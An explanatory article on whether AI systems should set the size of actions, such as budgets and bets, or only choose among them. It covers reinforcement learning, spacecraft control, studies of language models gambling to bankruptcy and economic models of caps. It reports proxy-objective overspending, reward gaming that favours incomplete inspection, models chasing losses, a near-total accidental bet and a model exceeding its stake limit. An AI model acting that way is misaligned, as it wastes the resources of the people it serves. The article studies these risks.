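# Letting AI set the size of an action or only choose the action

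## Choosing an action and choosing its size

An automated system that acts in the world can make two kinds of decision. It can choose which action to take, such as buying or selling, or starting a drug or waiting. It can also choose the size of the action, such as how much to spend, what dose to give, how much force to use, or how much access to take. People who put AI systems to work can hand over either decision or both. The division matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a harmless kind of action can become ruinous when there is too much of it.

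A shop could let an AI run its online advertising in one of three ways. The manager could write three complete campaigns (search ads at $10 a day, video ads at $20, a newsletter placement at $15) and let the AI pick one. Or the manager could choose the video ads and let the AI set their daily budget. Or the AI could choose both the campaign and its budget.

The list of three campaigns is a menu, a finite list of fully specified actions from which the system may pick. Each entry includes its price, so the manager knows in advance that the most expensive pick costs $20 a day. If the AI sets the budget instead, the manager has to restrain it with numerical limits. A cap is the largest size allowed for one action, while a cumulative limit is the largest total allowed over many actions or over a period. Either can be a hard limit, which blocks any action that exceeds it, or a soft limit, which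 gives a warning and lets someone override it.

Google's *About spending limits*, a help page for advertisers, describes both a cap and a cumulative limit. For most campaigns Google bills at most twice the average daily budget on any one day and 30.4 times that budget in a month. A $10 budget can therefore cost $20 on a busy day and $304 over the month, where the daily cap alone would let through about $608. (The labels depend on what counts as one action. If the action is a day's spending, $20 is a cap; counted click by click, it is already a cumulative limit.)

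But both of Google's limits are multiples of the budget, so an AI with permission to set the budget in effect sets its own limits. Restraining it requires a limit it cannot edit, which some advertising software offers. *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform* (Rijo, 2026) describes a product that lets an AI chat change live campaigns. Users can cap how far budgets may move, choose which changes need a person's approval and see every change in a log. Meta's *Ad Rules Change Spec*, the format for automatic changes to a budget or bid, requires the amount of the change but makes the limit optional. Meta also has a stricter arrangement for AI agents that connect to its advertising system. According to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026), an account owner can let an agent read performance data without letting it change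 budgets or campaigns.

Alignment risk here means the risk of harm because the system pursues something other than what its users want. It usually arises from a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only partly matches what people want. Suppose the shop wants paying customers but tells the AI to maximize clicks, and the video ads draw clicks mostly from children with no money. The AI picks the video ads, and if it also controls the budget, it has a reason to keep spending more, because the click count doesn't show when more spending stops helping the shop. An AI that does aim at paying customers can waste the same amount by mistake, for example by misjudging demand after a holiday and spending $200 on ads for a slow Monday. Better forecasts would fix that mistake, but they would only make the click-maximizing AI more efficient at getting clicks that don't help the shop.

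### The parameterized action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, has a formal object for decisions of this double kind. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, defined a parameterized action as a pair (a, x). The first part, a, comes from a finite set of distinct actions, A_d. The second part, x, consists of one or more continuous quantities from a set X_a that belongs to that particular action. The system's whole repertoire is then

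A = {(a, x) : a ∈ A_d, x ∈ X_a}.

Masson and colleagues kept the discrete action a separate from its continuous parameters x because a purely discrete set of actions doesn't allow fine adjustment, while a purely continuous one loses the distinction between kinds of action. The system's policy is split the same way. In a situation s, the probability of a complete action is π(a, x | s) = π^d(a | s) · π^a(x | s), the probability of picking a times the probability of picking x once a is chosen.

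Robot soccer is the standard illustration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses a simulated game in which a player can dash, turn, tackle or kick. A kick takes a power from 0 to 100 and a direction from −180 to 180 degrees, so a complete action might be kick(80, 15). Power is a size in the sense used here. Direction is also a parameter, but a kick to the left is no bigger than a kick to the right, so x is somewhat broader than size.

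The pair covers all three of the shop's arrangements. If each X_a holds a single budget, the AI chooses from a menu of campaigns with fixed budgets. If A_d holds only the video ads, the AI chooses only the size. With several campaigns and a range of budgets for each, it chooses both. A cap is the upper end of X_a. A cumulative limit is harder to represent because whether the AI may spend $20 today depends on what it spent earlier, so something has to keep a running total. The same notation suits AI agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes a tool call as (CALL, tool, arguments), and the amount of a payment or a budget would be one of the arguments.

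Unlike an action a chosen from a finite list, a continuous size x can drift out of range during training. Hausknecht and Stone ran into this problem as soon as they trained their players. Within a few hundred training updates, the players' parameters routinely exceeded their permitted ranges, and with further training they headed towards "astronomically large values". The cause was the critic, the part of the network that estimates how good an action is. Its estimates kept rising as a parameter increased, even past the parameter's bound. Hausknecht and Stone tried three ways of enforcing the bounds and trained two players with each. When they cancelled any update that pushed outward from a bound, players still attempted to dash at a power of 120. Squashing the output kept it within range, but it got stuck at the maximum or minimum. Only the method that shrank updates near a bound and reversed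 them beyond it produced players that could score.

This fault came from training, not from a misaligned goal, and it still occurs. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar, 2026) reports that two of five training runs of one version of its agent stalled on a hard soccer task because a parameter had stuck at its bound early on.

### Turning sizes into a menu

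One objection to this distinction is that any range of sizes can be cut into a menu, such as "spend $10", "spend $20" and "spend $30". Computers already do this. Meta takes budgets in the currency's smallest unit, such as cents, so a range from zero to $100 is a list of 10,001 entries. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind and Google controller, used in real buildings, that both switches equipment on or off and sets continuous targets such as water temperature. At each step it samples 100,000 permitted combinations, discards those it predicts will break a constraint, and picks from the rest. A menu can also hide a very large size in a single item. If "launch the national campaign" commits $5 million, an AI that may only pick from the menu can still spend $5 million.

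Agents that can choose any size within a range often use only its ends, which also blurs the distinction between choosing an action and choosing its size. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual continuous controllers in simulated robots with controllers that could output only the minimum or the maximum. Performance generally held up, and the ordinary controllers already favoured the extremes. When an action's effect on the objective is proportional to its size and the action carries no penalty, the best size is always at one end of the range, unless size makes no difference. A penalty that grows with the square of the size generally moves the best value to somewhere between the ends of the range. In the experiments, penalties on large actions also made the controllers use the extremes less.

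A range of sizes is interchangeable with a sufficiently long menu, so calling something a menu guarantees nothing. Choosing from a short menu of actions still seems to differ from choosing a size in two ways. First, a person can read a short menu. The manager has looked at all three campaigns and their prices, but nobody has looked at each of 10,001 budgets or 100,000 cooling settings, so menus that long give none of the same assurance. Second, sizes come in order. A $20 cap rules out every larger budget, including those nobody thought of, and economists have models of what such a cap is worth. No cap can rule out the worse kinds of campaign, so someone has to judge each kind separately.

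### Coarse and fine thrust in spacecraft

Dividing a range into fixed levels also reduces performance. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* by training 480 agents to steer a small simulated spacecraft near another one. In the docking task, the craft had to come within 10 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. In the inspection task, it had to fly around the target until it had seen all 99 marked points on the surface. Some agents could set any thrust up to a cap. Others doing the same task had between 3 and 101 evenly spaced levels, where three levels meant full thrust one way, nothing, or full thrust the other way. Hamilton and colleagues ran each setup with a cap of 1 newton per axis and again with 0.1 newton.

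The table shows the share of tests that succeeded and the fuel used, measured as the total change in speed the thrusters produced. The fuel figures leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results.

| Task and cap | 3 levels | 101 levels | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, 1 N | 0%, 9.6 m/s | 100%, 293 m/s | 57%, 13.2 m/s |
| Docking, 0.1 N | 0%, 15.1 m/s | 72%, 99.0 m/s | 84%, 11.6 m/s |
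| Inspection, 1 N | 47%, 7.2 m/s | 18%, 15.2 m/s | 45%, 13.0 m/s |
| Inspection, 0.1 N | 46%, 5.2 m/s | 0%, 5.8 m/s | 100%, 10.8 m/s |

Three thrust levels were too coarse for docking, and the craft used up its 2,000 seconds without arriving. Adding more levels did not steadily improve the results. Agents with 101 levels could choose any thrust between −1 and 1 newton in steps of 0.02 newtons, so they had nearly the same options as the continuous agents. They docked every time, in well under half the time the continuous agents took, but burned 22 times as much fuel. The physics was the same, so the difference presumably comes from how the two kinds of agent explore during training. Agents with only nine levels, set at zero and at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 newton in each direction, did better than those with 101 evenly spaced levels. They also docked every time, using 43 m/s of delta-v.

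The largest possible burn was the same across each row of the table. Agents with three thrust levels can use full thrust, as continuous agents can, and it is the only thrust available to them. To make the largest burn smaller, Hamilton and colleagues had to lower the cap on thrust. This raised the continuous agents' success rate in both tasks and cut their fuel use. For the 101-level agents in docking, it cut fuel use by two thirds but lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points.

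The inspection results also include a small example of a reward that imperfectly measures the task. Hamilton and colleagues named three levels with the 0.1-newton cap as the best configuration for inspection, and *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a later summary of the research programme, likewise calls discrete thrust the best fit. The three-level agents earned the highest reward score under that cap, 8.98 against 8.73 for continuous thrust, although five levels with the 1-newton cap scored slightly higher, at 9.06. But the three-level agents with the 0.1-newton cap saw every point in only 46% of tests, while the continuous agents under the same cap did so in all of them. In testing, the reward added 0.1 for each point seen and subtracted 0.1 for each metre per second of fuel used, with no bonus for finishing. Missing two or three points lowered the three-level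 agents' score by about 0.2, while saving fuel raised it by nearly 0.6, so they outscored the continuous agents even though an operator who needs the whole surface inspected would prefer the continuous ones.

In the newer *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), an agent with continuous thrust avoided debris more reliably than one with seven fixed thrust options. Hamilton and colleagues used one algorithm throughout, but these two agents used different learning algorithms, so the fixed options may not explain all of the difference.

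### Four questions for any case

Since the word "menu" settles so little, it helps to ask the same specific things of a betting program, an insulin pump or an autopilot:

1. Who sets the size? It may be the AI, a person, or whoever wrote the menu. In the shop, the manager sets it until the AI gets control of the budget.
2. What bounds one action? There may be a cap, and it matters whether the AI can move it, as an AI that sets a Google budget can.
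3. What bounds the total? Many small actions can add up to a large one, and a cap on each does nothing about that.
4. Did the harm come from the choice or from the size? One test is to keep the choice and imagine an ordinary size. If the video ads would have done no damage at $20 a day, the size was at fault. If the ads were fraudulent, no budget would have made them acceptable.

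## Language models that set their own bets

At a slot machine, the action is to bet or stop, and its size is the stake. An experimenter can easily hand over one choice without the other, so gambling is a convenient test of whether control over size adds its own risk. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* The paper's latest version, from November 2026 for the NeurIPS conference, covers six models and adds a series of controls.

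Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Bet size doesn't change this average, so a player who wants to keep the money should stop before the first bet. In half of the games, every bet was $10 and the model could only bet or stop. In the other half, the model also set the stake, from $5 to $100. Each model played 3,200 games under 32 prompts, each with up to five optional additions, such as an instruction to maximize reward or to set a target first.

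| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, own bets | Rounds, fixed $10 | Rounds, own bets | Average own bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.8 |

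Every model went bankrupt more often when it set its own bets, but this comparison is biased toward the fixed stake. At $10 a bet, a model has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and a player who never stopped would last 100 rounds on average. These models stopped after two to nine rounds, so they could hardly have gone bankrupt. Also, the best stake in this game is zero, so letting a model choose its stake could only hurt it or make no difference.

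Bets could also exceed the $100 ceiling, because the prompt allowed any amount up to the current balance, which grows with each win. In one transcript from the 2025 version, GPT-4o-mini bet its whole balance of $260, won, and then bet all $780 and lost it.

### Equal caps

Because the $10 stake was small, Lee and colleagues gave both sides the same cap. With a cap of $30, for example, one set of games had a fixed stake of $30, while in the other the model could bet any amount up to $30. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash with all five additions in the prompt, and each model played 50 games on each side. The bankruptcy rate was still higher with self-chosen bets, by 7.3 percentage points at a cap of $10, 37.3 at $30, 22.0 at $50 and 45.3 at $70.

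The models went bankrupt more often when they set their own bets, even though they bet less. When GPT-4o-mini could choose any bet up to $70, it bet $20.8 on average and went bankrupt in 40% of games. It played all 50 games and always bet again after its first loss. With the stake fixed at $70, it never went bankrupt, because it bet in only 18 of the 50 games and never bet again after a loss.

Gemini is the better test, since it rarely refused to bet. With the $30 cap, it played nearly every game whether the stakes were fixed or its own, and after a first loss it bet again 94% of the time with fixed stakes and 98% with its own. Its own bets were slightly smaller on average ($27.2 against $29.6), yet it went bankrupt in 66% of games with them and 12% with fixed stakes. This is probably the strongest result for the view that control over size is harmful in itself. But many of the fixed-stake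 games must have ended because Gemini quit. A player who never quit would lose the first four $30 bets, enough to empty a $100 balance, in 24% of games.

An imposed size isn't safe merely because somebody else imposed it. Gemini went bankrupt in 66% of games with the stake fixed at $50, against 84% when it chose. (Live trading has the same problem: in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a slider fixed the agents' leverage, or borrowed exposure, while volatility varied 5.7-fold.)

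The gap also depends heavily on the prompt. Under the plain prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any cap, whether they chose their own bets or played with fixed ones. Gemini still went bankrupt more often with its own bets at the $30 and $70 caps, but less often at $10 and $50. At $70, it went bankrupt in 34% of games with its own bets and 10% of games with fixed bets.

### When the model can change its bet

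Letting a model set its own stake gives it several freedoms, which Lee and colleagues tried to separate using LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model with publicly available weights. They first fixed the stake at $70. Then they let the model choose a stake once and keep it, then choose a new one each round, and finally they raised the cap from $70 to $100.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Games with any bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds |
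|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA, once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 |
| LLaMA, each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 |
| LLaMA, each round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 |

Neither letting the model set its bet once nor widening the range of bets had much effect. Almost all of the increase in bankruptcies came when the model could change its bet between rounds. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from being able to revise the bet after a loss. They attribute bankruptcy to repeated betting rather than large bets, since the games with the most bankruptcies had the smallest average bets.

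That reading fits the numbers, but the two games differ in more than who sets the size. When the balance falls below $70, the imposed stake becomes whatever is left. A player who loses the first bet has $30 and must either bet all of it or quit. LLaMA declined that bet in 82% of cases. Had it accepted every time, at least 49% of the games it played would have ended in bankruptcy by the second round, because two losses in a row are that likely. So the 2% is weak evidence about whether the imposed size was safe. It reflects that LLaMA usually quit when the alternative was to bet everything, and often didn't bet at all (39 of the 100 games).

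A model that can revise its bet never faces that choice, because after losing it can bet a small amount and stay in the game. A cleaner comparison would impose a stake that shrinks with the balance, such as a third of the remaining money. If LLaMA also played for 16 rounds under that rule, the availability of small bets would explain the longer play, and control over the bet size would matter much less.

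The main experiment comes close to this, because a fixed $10 bet stays affordable after a loss. With that bet, LLaMA bet again after its first loss in 94% of games, compared with 95% when it set its own bets. So much of the jump from 18% to 100% in the table is due to the $70 stake. But LLaMA still stopped after 9 rounds on average with fixed $10 bets and after 28 with its own, so being able to set the stake does seem to keep it playing longer.

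A gambler who bets $10 on every spin and never quits has about a 28% chance of going bankrupt by round 28. The chance rises to about 62% at $20 a spin, LLaMA's average bet when it chose the amount. LLaMA went bankrupt in 72% of the games where it chose. This comparison is rough because real games varied in length and stakes, but it suggests that longer play and larger bets both contributed, and that neither would have been enough alone.

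### Limiting the total

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply betting more money in total. In the games with a $70 cap, they counted only bankruptcies that occurred by the time total stakes reached $100. The gap in bankruptcy rates between self-chosen and fixed bets shrank from 24–53 percentage points to 3.7–14.0. By this measure, most of the gap arises after the first $100 of betting.

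The cutoff is severe, however, because nobody can lose $100 without staking at least $100, so it counts only games in which every bet lost. With a cutoff of $200, the gap is 12 to 25 points. Self-chosen bets did worse at all six cutoffs Lee and colleagues tried and in all four combinations of model and prompt. But with 50 games on each side, the individual differences are uncertain, and the researchers picked the cutoffs after running the games.

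The same figures can be used to estimate the effect of a limit on total stakes. GPT-4.1-mini went bankrupt in 56% of the games in which it set its own bets, but in only 8% before its total stakes passed $100. For Gemini under the full prompt, the figures are 62% and 26%. If the models played the same way up to the limit, a hard limit of $100 on total stakes would have prevented well over half of these bankruptcies while still letting the model choose the size of each bet. The starting balance does not limit total stakes, because a model can bet its winnings.

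### After losses and after wins

The models raised their bets less often after losing than after winning, which suggests that revising bets after a loss was not the main danger. In the 2025 version, which covered four of the six models, they raised their bets 14.5% of the time after one win, 22.0% after five wins in a row, and between 7% and 10% after losses. In the main experiment, 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies came on a single large first bet, with no earlier loss to chase. The size of the bet alone caused these bankruptcies, and a modest cap would have prevented all of them.

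The models' explanations do mention losses. Shortly before going bankrupt on an $80 bet, GPT-4o-mini wrote that "a win could help recover some of the losses". In a keyword count, five of the six models used more language of this kind when they set their own bets. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its bet, so Lee and colleagues also intervened on the networks directly. They compared the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma before unusually high and unusually low bets, and took the difference as a direction they could add or remove. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it raised Gemma's bets somewhat more after a loss than after a win, which is some evidence that losses in particular affect bet size, at least in one small model.

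(The 2025 version had instead traced LLaMA's gambling to 441 individual features of the network. When the 2026 version tested a direction built from features of this type, it left the bets unchanged.)

On balance, letting the model change its bets increased the harm, but much of the increase came from the model's decisions to keep playing. When it could pick a comfortable stake, it stayed in a game it should have left. Control over the size of a bet is therefore harder to separate from control over whether to bet than the design suggests, because whoever sets the stake also affects how attractive betting is.

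### Choosing among gambles

The slot machine has only one kind of bet. In a second task, Lee and colleagues offered a menu each round. The model could take its money and leave, or pick a 50% chance of 1.8 times its stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. All three gambles lose 10% on average. They differ in how far the results scatter: on a $10 stake, the standard deviation is $9, $15.6 and $27. Picking the last of these is a riskier choice at the same size. (This exact match applies to the runs with LLaMA and Gemma, so shifts in the other four models are harder to interpret.)

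When prompts told the models to set themselves a target, the share of decisions that went to the most volatile gamble rose by 11.3 percentage points across the six models, and the bankruptcy rate rose by 17.0 points. LLaMA's share rose from 20.5% to 28.3%, while Gemma almost never picked that gamble with or without a target. The size of the shift is uncertain for the GPT models because many of their replies broke off before the final decision. In the replies that reached one, their share was 5.5% under the plain prompt and 19.6% with a target.

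So choice carries risk even when somebody else sets the stake. The riskiest gamble doesn't account for all of the harm. Claude-3.5-Haiku went bankrupt in 42.4% of games with a target and 21.4% without one, though it picked the most volatile gamble less than 5% of the time. A likelier explanation is that the target kept it playing. With $66 left in one game, it wrote: "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game." Models also tended to raise their targets as they played, so reaching one didn't necessarily end the game.

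With fixed stakes, larger bets again led to more bankruptcies, from 5.8% of games at $10 to 46.5% at $70. Letting the models choose an amount up to the same cap mostly made games longer. It did not sharply raise bankruptcy, unlike in the slot machine experiment, which the same paper ran on the same models. The cap mattered more than who chose the amount, and the target prompt was the next most important factor.

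### Mistakes, prompts and newer models

Whether this is an alignment problem or a mistake depends partly on what the model does when it knows the better choice. Lee and colleagues added an instruction to the slot-machine prompt saying that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. With a $70 cap and self-chosen bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. Those bankruptcies look like a mistake that information can correct. LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of its games after reading that it should stop, down from 82%. Stating only the payout and the win rate, without the conclusion, helped less. Among prompts with the same number of additions, it was associated with a bankruptcy rate about 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

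The prompt alone can largely determine whether a model keeps gambling. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) let GPT-4.1 set its own bets on simulated slot machines while playing a rich, middle-income or poor person. As a rich person with $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth, it played 1.1 rounds on average. As a poor person with $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks, it played 37.4 rounds on average, with an average bet of only $6.74, and reached the 50-round limit in more than half of its games. The model had the same freedom to size its bets in every role, so that freedom is evidently not enough to produce long losing sessions.

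The six models in the main study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. Indirect evidence suggests that newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models one-off choices between two gambles. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, almost always picked the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models did not. These included Gemini-2.5-Flash, which Lee and colleagues used, and GPT-4.1, a larger version of another model they used. A reasoning model that maximized the average payoff would not play the slot machine. But the one-off choices involved no running balance, so they can't show what a model does after a string of losses.

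Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models from 2026 play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may raise by any amount up to all of their chips. The study varied how many chips one model started with. With 500 or 100 chips instead of 1,000, most models entered fewer hands, and several also raised less often. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Most models therefore became more cautious when short of chips, rather than betting desperately. However, having few chips is different from having just lost them, and the study measured how often models raised before the shared cards appeared, not how much they raised.

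Newer models can still get the size badly wrong by accident. *KellyBench* (2026) tests how models manage betting money over a long series of football matches. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, which sizes a bet according to the bettor's advantage, but many then staked flat or round amounts instead. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the rule but never managed to call it, because it kept formatting its tool calls incorrectly. Its run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000 on Burnley against Luton, 98% of its remaining money. This error can be explained without a bad goal or a wish to win back losses, and a hard cap on bet size would have prevented it.

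### Stakes as a signal of confidence

Every spin of the slot machine has the same odds, so the size of a bet can't reflect any useful knowledge. When some bets are better than others and a model is free to choose its stakes, an observer can use them to see which bets it trusts. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition the three models only made predictions, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and played four rounds of 150 bets, and they could not stake more in a round than their balance.

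| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

A plain yes or no would have hidden this difference. Someone deciding which of the models' predictions to check could use the stakes as an easy guide. Predictions made with stakes were only slightly more accurate than those made without them (81.5% against 79.1%), and that gap could be chance.

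Timing probably explains part of the pattern. The models learned as they went, and in the betting condition their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Their balance also rose, from one million coins to an average of 4.3 million at the start of the last round. In the first round they could afford about 6,700 coins per bet on average, so large bets cluster in the later rounds, when the models were more accurate anyway. The smallest bets were about as accurate as the first-round average, so they look less like expressions of doubt. But timing can't explain the 98.8% accuracy at the top of the table, which is far above the average of any round.

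The models finished with 6.7 million coins on average. If they had split their whole balance equally over the 150 bets, with the same accuracy in each round, they would have finished with about 7.0 million. Qwen 3 Max Thinking beat that benchmark in all three of its runs, Mistral Large 2 in one of three and Grok 4 Expert in none. An observer could have learned something from the stakes Mistral Large 2 and Grok 4 Expert chose, even though both models would have earned more with equal stakes in most of their runs.

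The model also exceeded the limit on total stakes in three of the nine betting runs. It staked about 0.2% more than its balance allowed, apparently because it added up its bets wrongly. Todasco recommends enforcing such limits outside the model.

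## How economists model limits on a biased agent

Anyone who enforces a limit from outside the model has to choose its size, and a badly chosen limit can do more harm than good. Economists have studied this choice since 1977, when Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem, the subject of *On The Theory of Delegation*. In this problem, a principal (the person in charge) hands a decision to an agent who knows more about the situation but has slightly different goals. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, ceilings on government deficits and maximum tariffs among the rules economists have analysed this way.

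In the standard model, the right size of the action is θ, which the agent sees and the principal doesn't. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is a constant bias toward larger actions. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions or punish it for bad ones, and can only announce in advance which sizes it allows. The agent then takes the allowed size nearest to θ + b. If it takes size a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so missing by $20 is four times as bad as missing by $10.

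Suppose a shop lets an AI set the daily budget for its video ads, and the right budget is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, depending on demand that only the AI can see. The AI aims for clicks, so its target is always $25 above the right budget. On a scale where $100 is 1, its bias is b = 0.25.

### The best cap

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this model to AI and read a cap as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. Under a cap c of at least b, the AI spends θ + b as long as that is below c, and otherwise spends c. The cap therefore starts to bind at θ = c − b. Below that point the principal loses b² every time, and above it the loss is (c − θ)². With θ uniform between 0 and 1, the average loss is

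L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which simplifies to L(c) = cb² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3. Its slope is b² − (1 − c)². The slope is zero at c = 1 − b, so the best cap for the shop is $75.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, explain this result intuitively. The best cap is the size the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds. For example, a $75 cap binds when the right budget is between $50 and $100, and the average of those budgets is $75. The formula works for biases up to one half. Beyond that, the best cap is one half and always binds, so the AI no longer affects the size.

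The table compares the cap with other rules the shop could use. The typical error is the square root of the average loss, converted to dollars.

| What the AI may spend | Average loss | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 only | 0.0833 | $28.9 | $50 |
| Any amount | 0.0625 | $25.0 | $25 |
| $31.25 or $68.75 | 0.0482 | $21.9 | $43.75 |
| $25, $50 or $75 | 0.0443 | $21.0 | $37.50 |
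| Any amount up to $75 | 0.0417 | $20.4 | $25 |

The cap removes a third of the loss from giving the AI full freedom, and all of this gain comes on busy days. When the right budget is below $50, the AI still overspends by $25, and when it is above $75, the cap keeps spending below what the shop would want. The best cap removes a share 4b/3 of the loss, so it helps less when the bias is smaller. For an AI that overspends by $10, it removes only 13%.

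The cap also widens the range of biases at which the shop should let the AI set the budget. Without a cap, letting the AI choose beats a fixed $50 budget only if the bias is below about $29. With the best cap, it is better at any bias below $50.

### Why the cap beats a short menu

The third row of the table is the best possible menu of two budgets. In general, the two budgets lie 1/4 − b² above and below the midpoint, and the menu's average loss is 1/12 − (1/4 − b²)². The menu does better than full freedom here because it rules out very large budgets, but it leaves a gap of $37.50 between the two it allows.

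When the AI wants a budget inside the gap, it takes the nearer edge. In the lower half of the gap it rounds down, which offsets some of its overspending. In the upper half it rounds up and overspends by more. If b is the AI's bias and s is the distance to the nearer edge, the loss is (b − s)² when it rounds down and (b + s)² when it rounds up. Both are equally likely, so the loss averages b² + s². The gap therefore leaves average overspending unchanged and only adds imprecision, which increases the average loss by s².

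Over a gap of width w, this adds w³/12 to the average loss. For the two-item menu, the addition is 0.0044, about two thirds of the difference between its loss and the cap's. A menu of six evenly spaced budgets from $25 to $75 would reduce the loss to 0.0421, nearly as low as the cap's, so a long menu is again almost the same as a range. Holmström proved that with a uniform θ, squared losses and a constant bias, no other fixed set of allowed sizes does better than a range with the right limit.

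### When a menu or a gap is better

The cancellation depends on all budgets being equally likely. Jia gives an example where it fails, with a bias of 0.1. In the shop's terms, the right budget is either $40 or $90, with equal probability, and the AI prefers $50 or $100. If the shop allows only $40 and $90, the AI always picks the right one, because $50 is closer to $40 than to $90. No cap can do this. The best cap, $90, gives the right budget on busy days but lets the AI overspend by $10 on quiet ones, for an average loss of 0.005. The menu still beats the best cap if other budgets are possible but sufficiently rare.

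A cap also corrects only overspending. Suppose the shop knows that its AI is off by $25 but thinks it equally likely to overspend or underspend. A $75 cap never binds on an underspending AI, and the average loss is 0.052. The two-item menu works equally well in both directions, and its average loss is still 0.048. Adding a $25 floor to the cap brings the loss back to 0.042, so limiting the range at both ends works better than either the cap alone or the menu.

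The bias may also grow with the size needed. The formula 1 − b then no longer applies, but a cap can be even more useful. An uncapped AI that always spends 50% more than the right budget overspends by almost nothing on a quiet day and by $50 on the busiest. The best cap happens to be $75 again, and it cuts the average loss from 0.083 to 0.021.

Short menus work best when the agent reacts too little to the state. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that a menu of two sizes is best if the agent's bias is sensitive enough to the state. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a gap in the menu helps by pushing an under-reacting agent to more extreme choices. For example, an under-reacting AI might want to spend between $40 and $60 when the right budgets run from $0 to $100. If it can choose any amount, its average loss is 0.053, and no cap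 improves on that. If it can choose only $25 or $75, the loss falls to 0.021.

Squared losses describe catastrophes poorly. If any budget above $90 would bankrupt the shop, the formula doesn't protect it from an AI with a bias of $5, because it recommends a cap of $95. The cap then has to be based on which budgets are dangerous rather than on the AI's bias. Sometimes the dangerous sizes are in the middle of the range, as with a motor that shakes itself apart at certain speeds. A menu can leave out just those speeds, but a cap that excludes them also excludes every speed above them.

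Ball and Gao found that a gap can also help when the agent has to work to learn θ. If the agent can always fall back on its favourite guess, it has less reason to investigate. Removing the sizes around that guess makes ignorance worse for the agent. Under some conditions, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to an unbiased one, because the gap can then punish ignorance with less harm to the principal.

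Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed in *Optimal delegation* that letting the agent choose within a range is best if the two parties' preferences are close enough. Under what economists call the ally principle, a better-aligned agent should get more discretion. Alonso and Matouschek found that this principle can fail where a range isn't the best rule, so better alignment doesn't always justify looser limits.

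### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the principal has known how often each size is the right one. A paper by He and colleagues drops this assumption and judges a rule by its worst-case loss, meaning its average loss at the value of θ where the rule does worst. For a bias b of up to one half, no fixed rule does better than letting the agent choose any size from 0 to 1, which has a worst-case loss of b². For a larger bias, the best fixed rule sets the size at one half, with a worst-case loss of 1/4.

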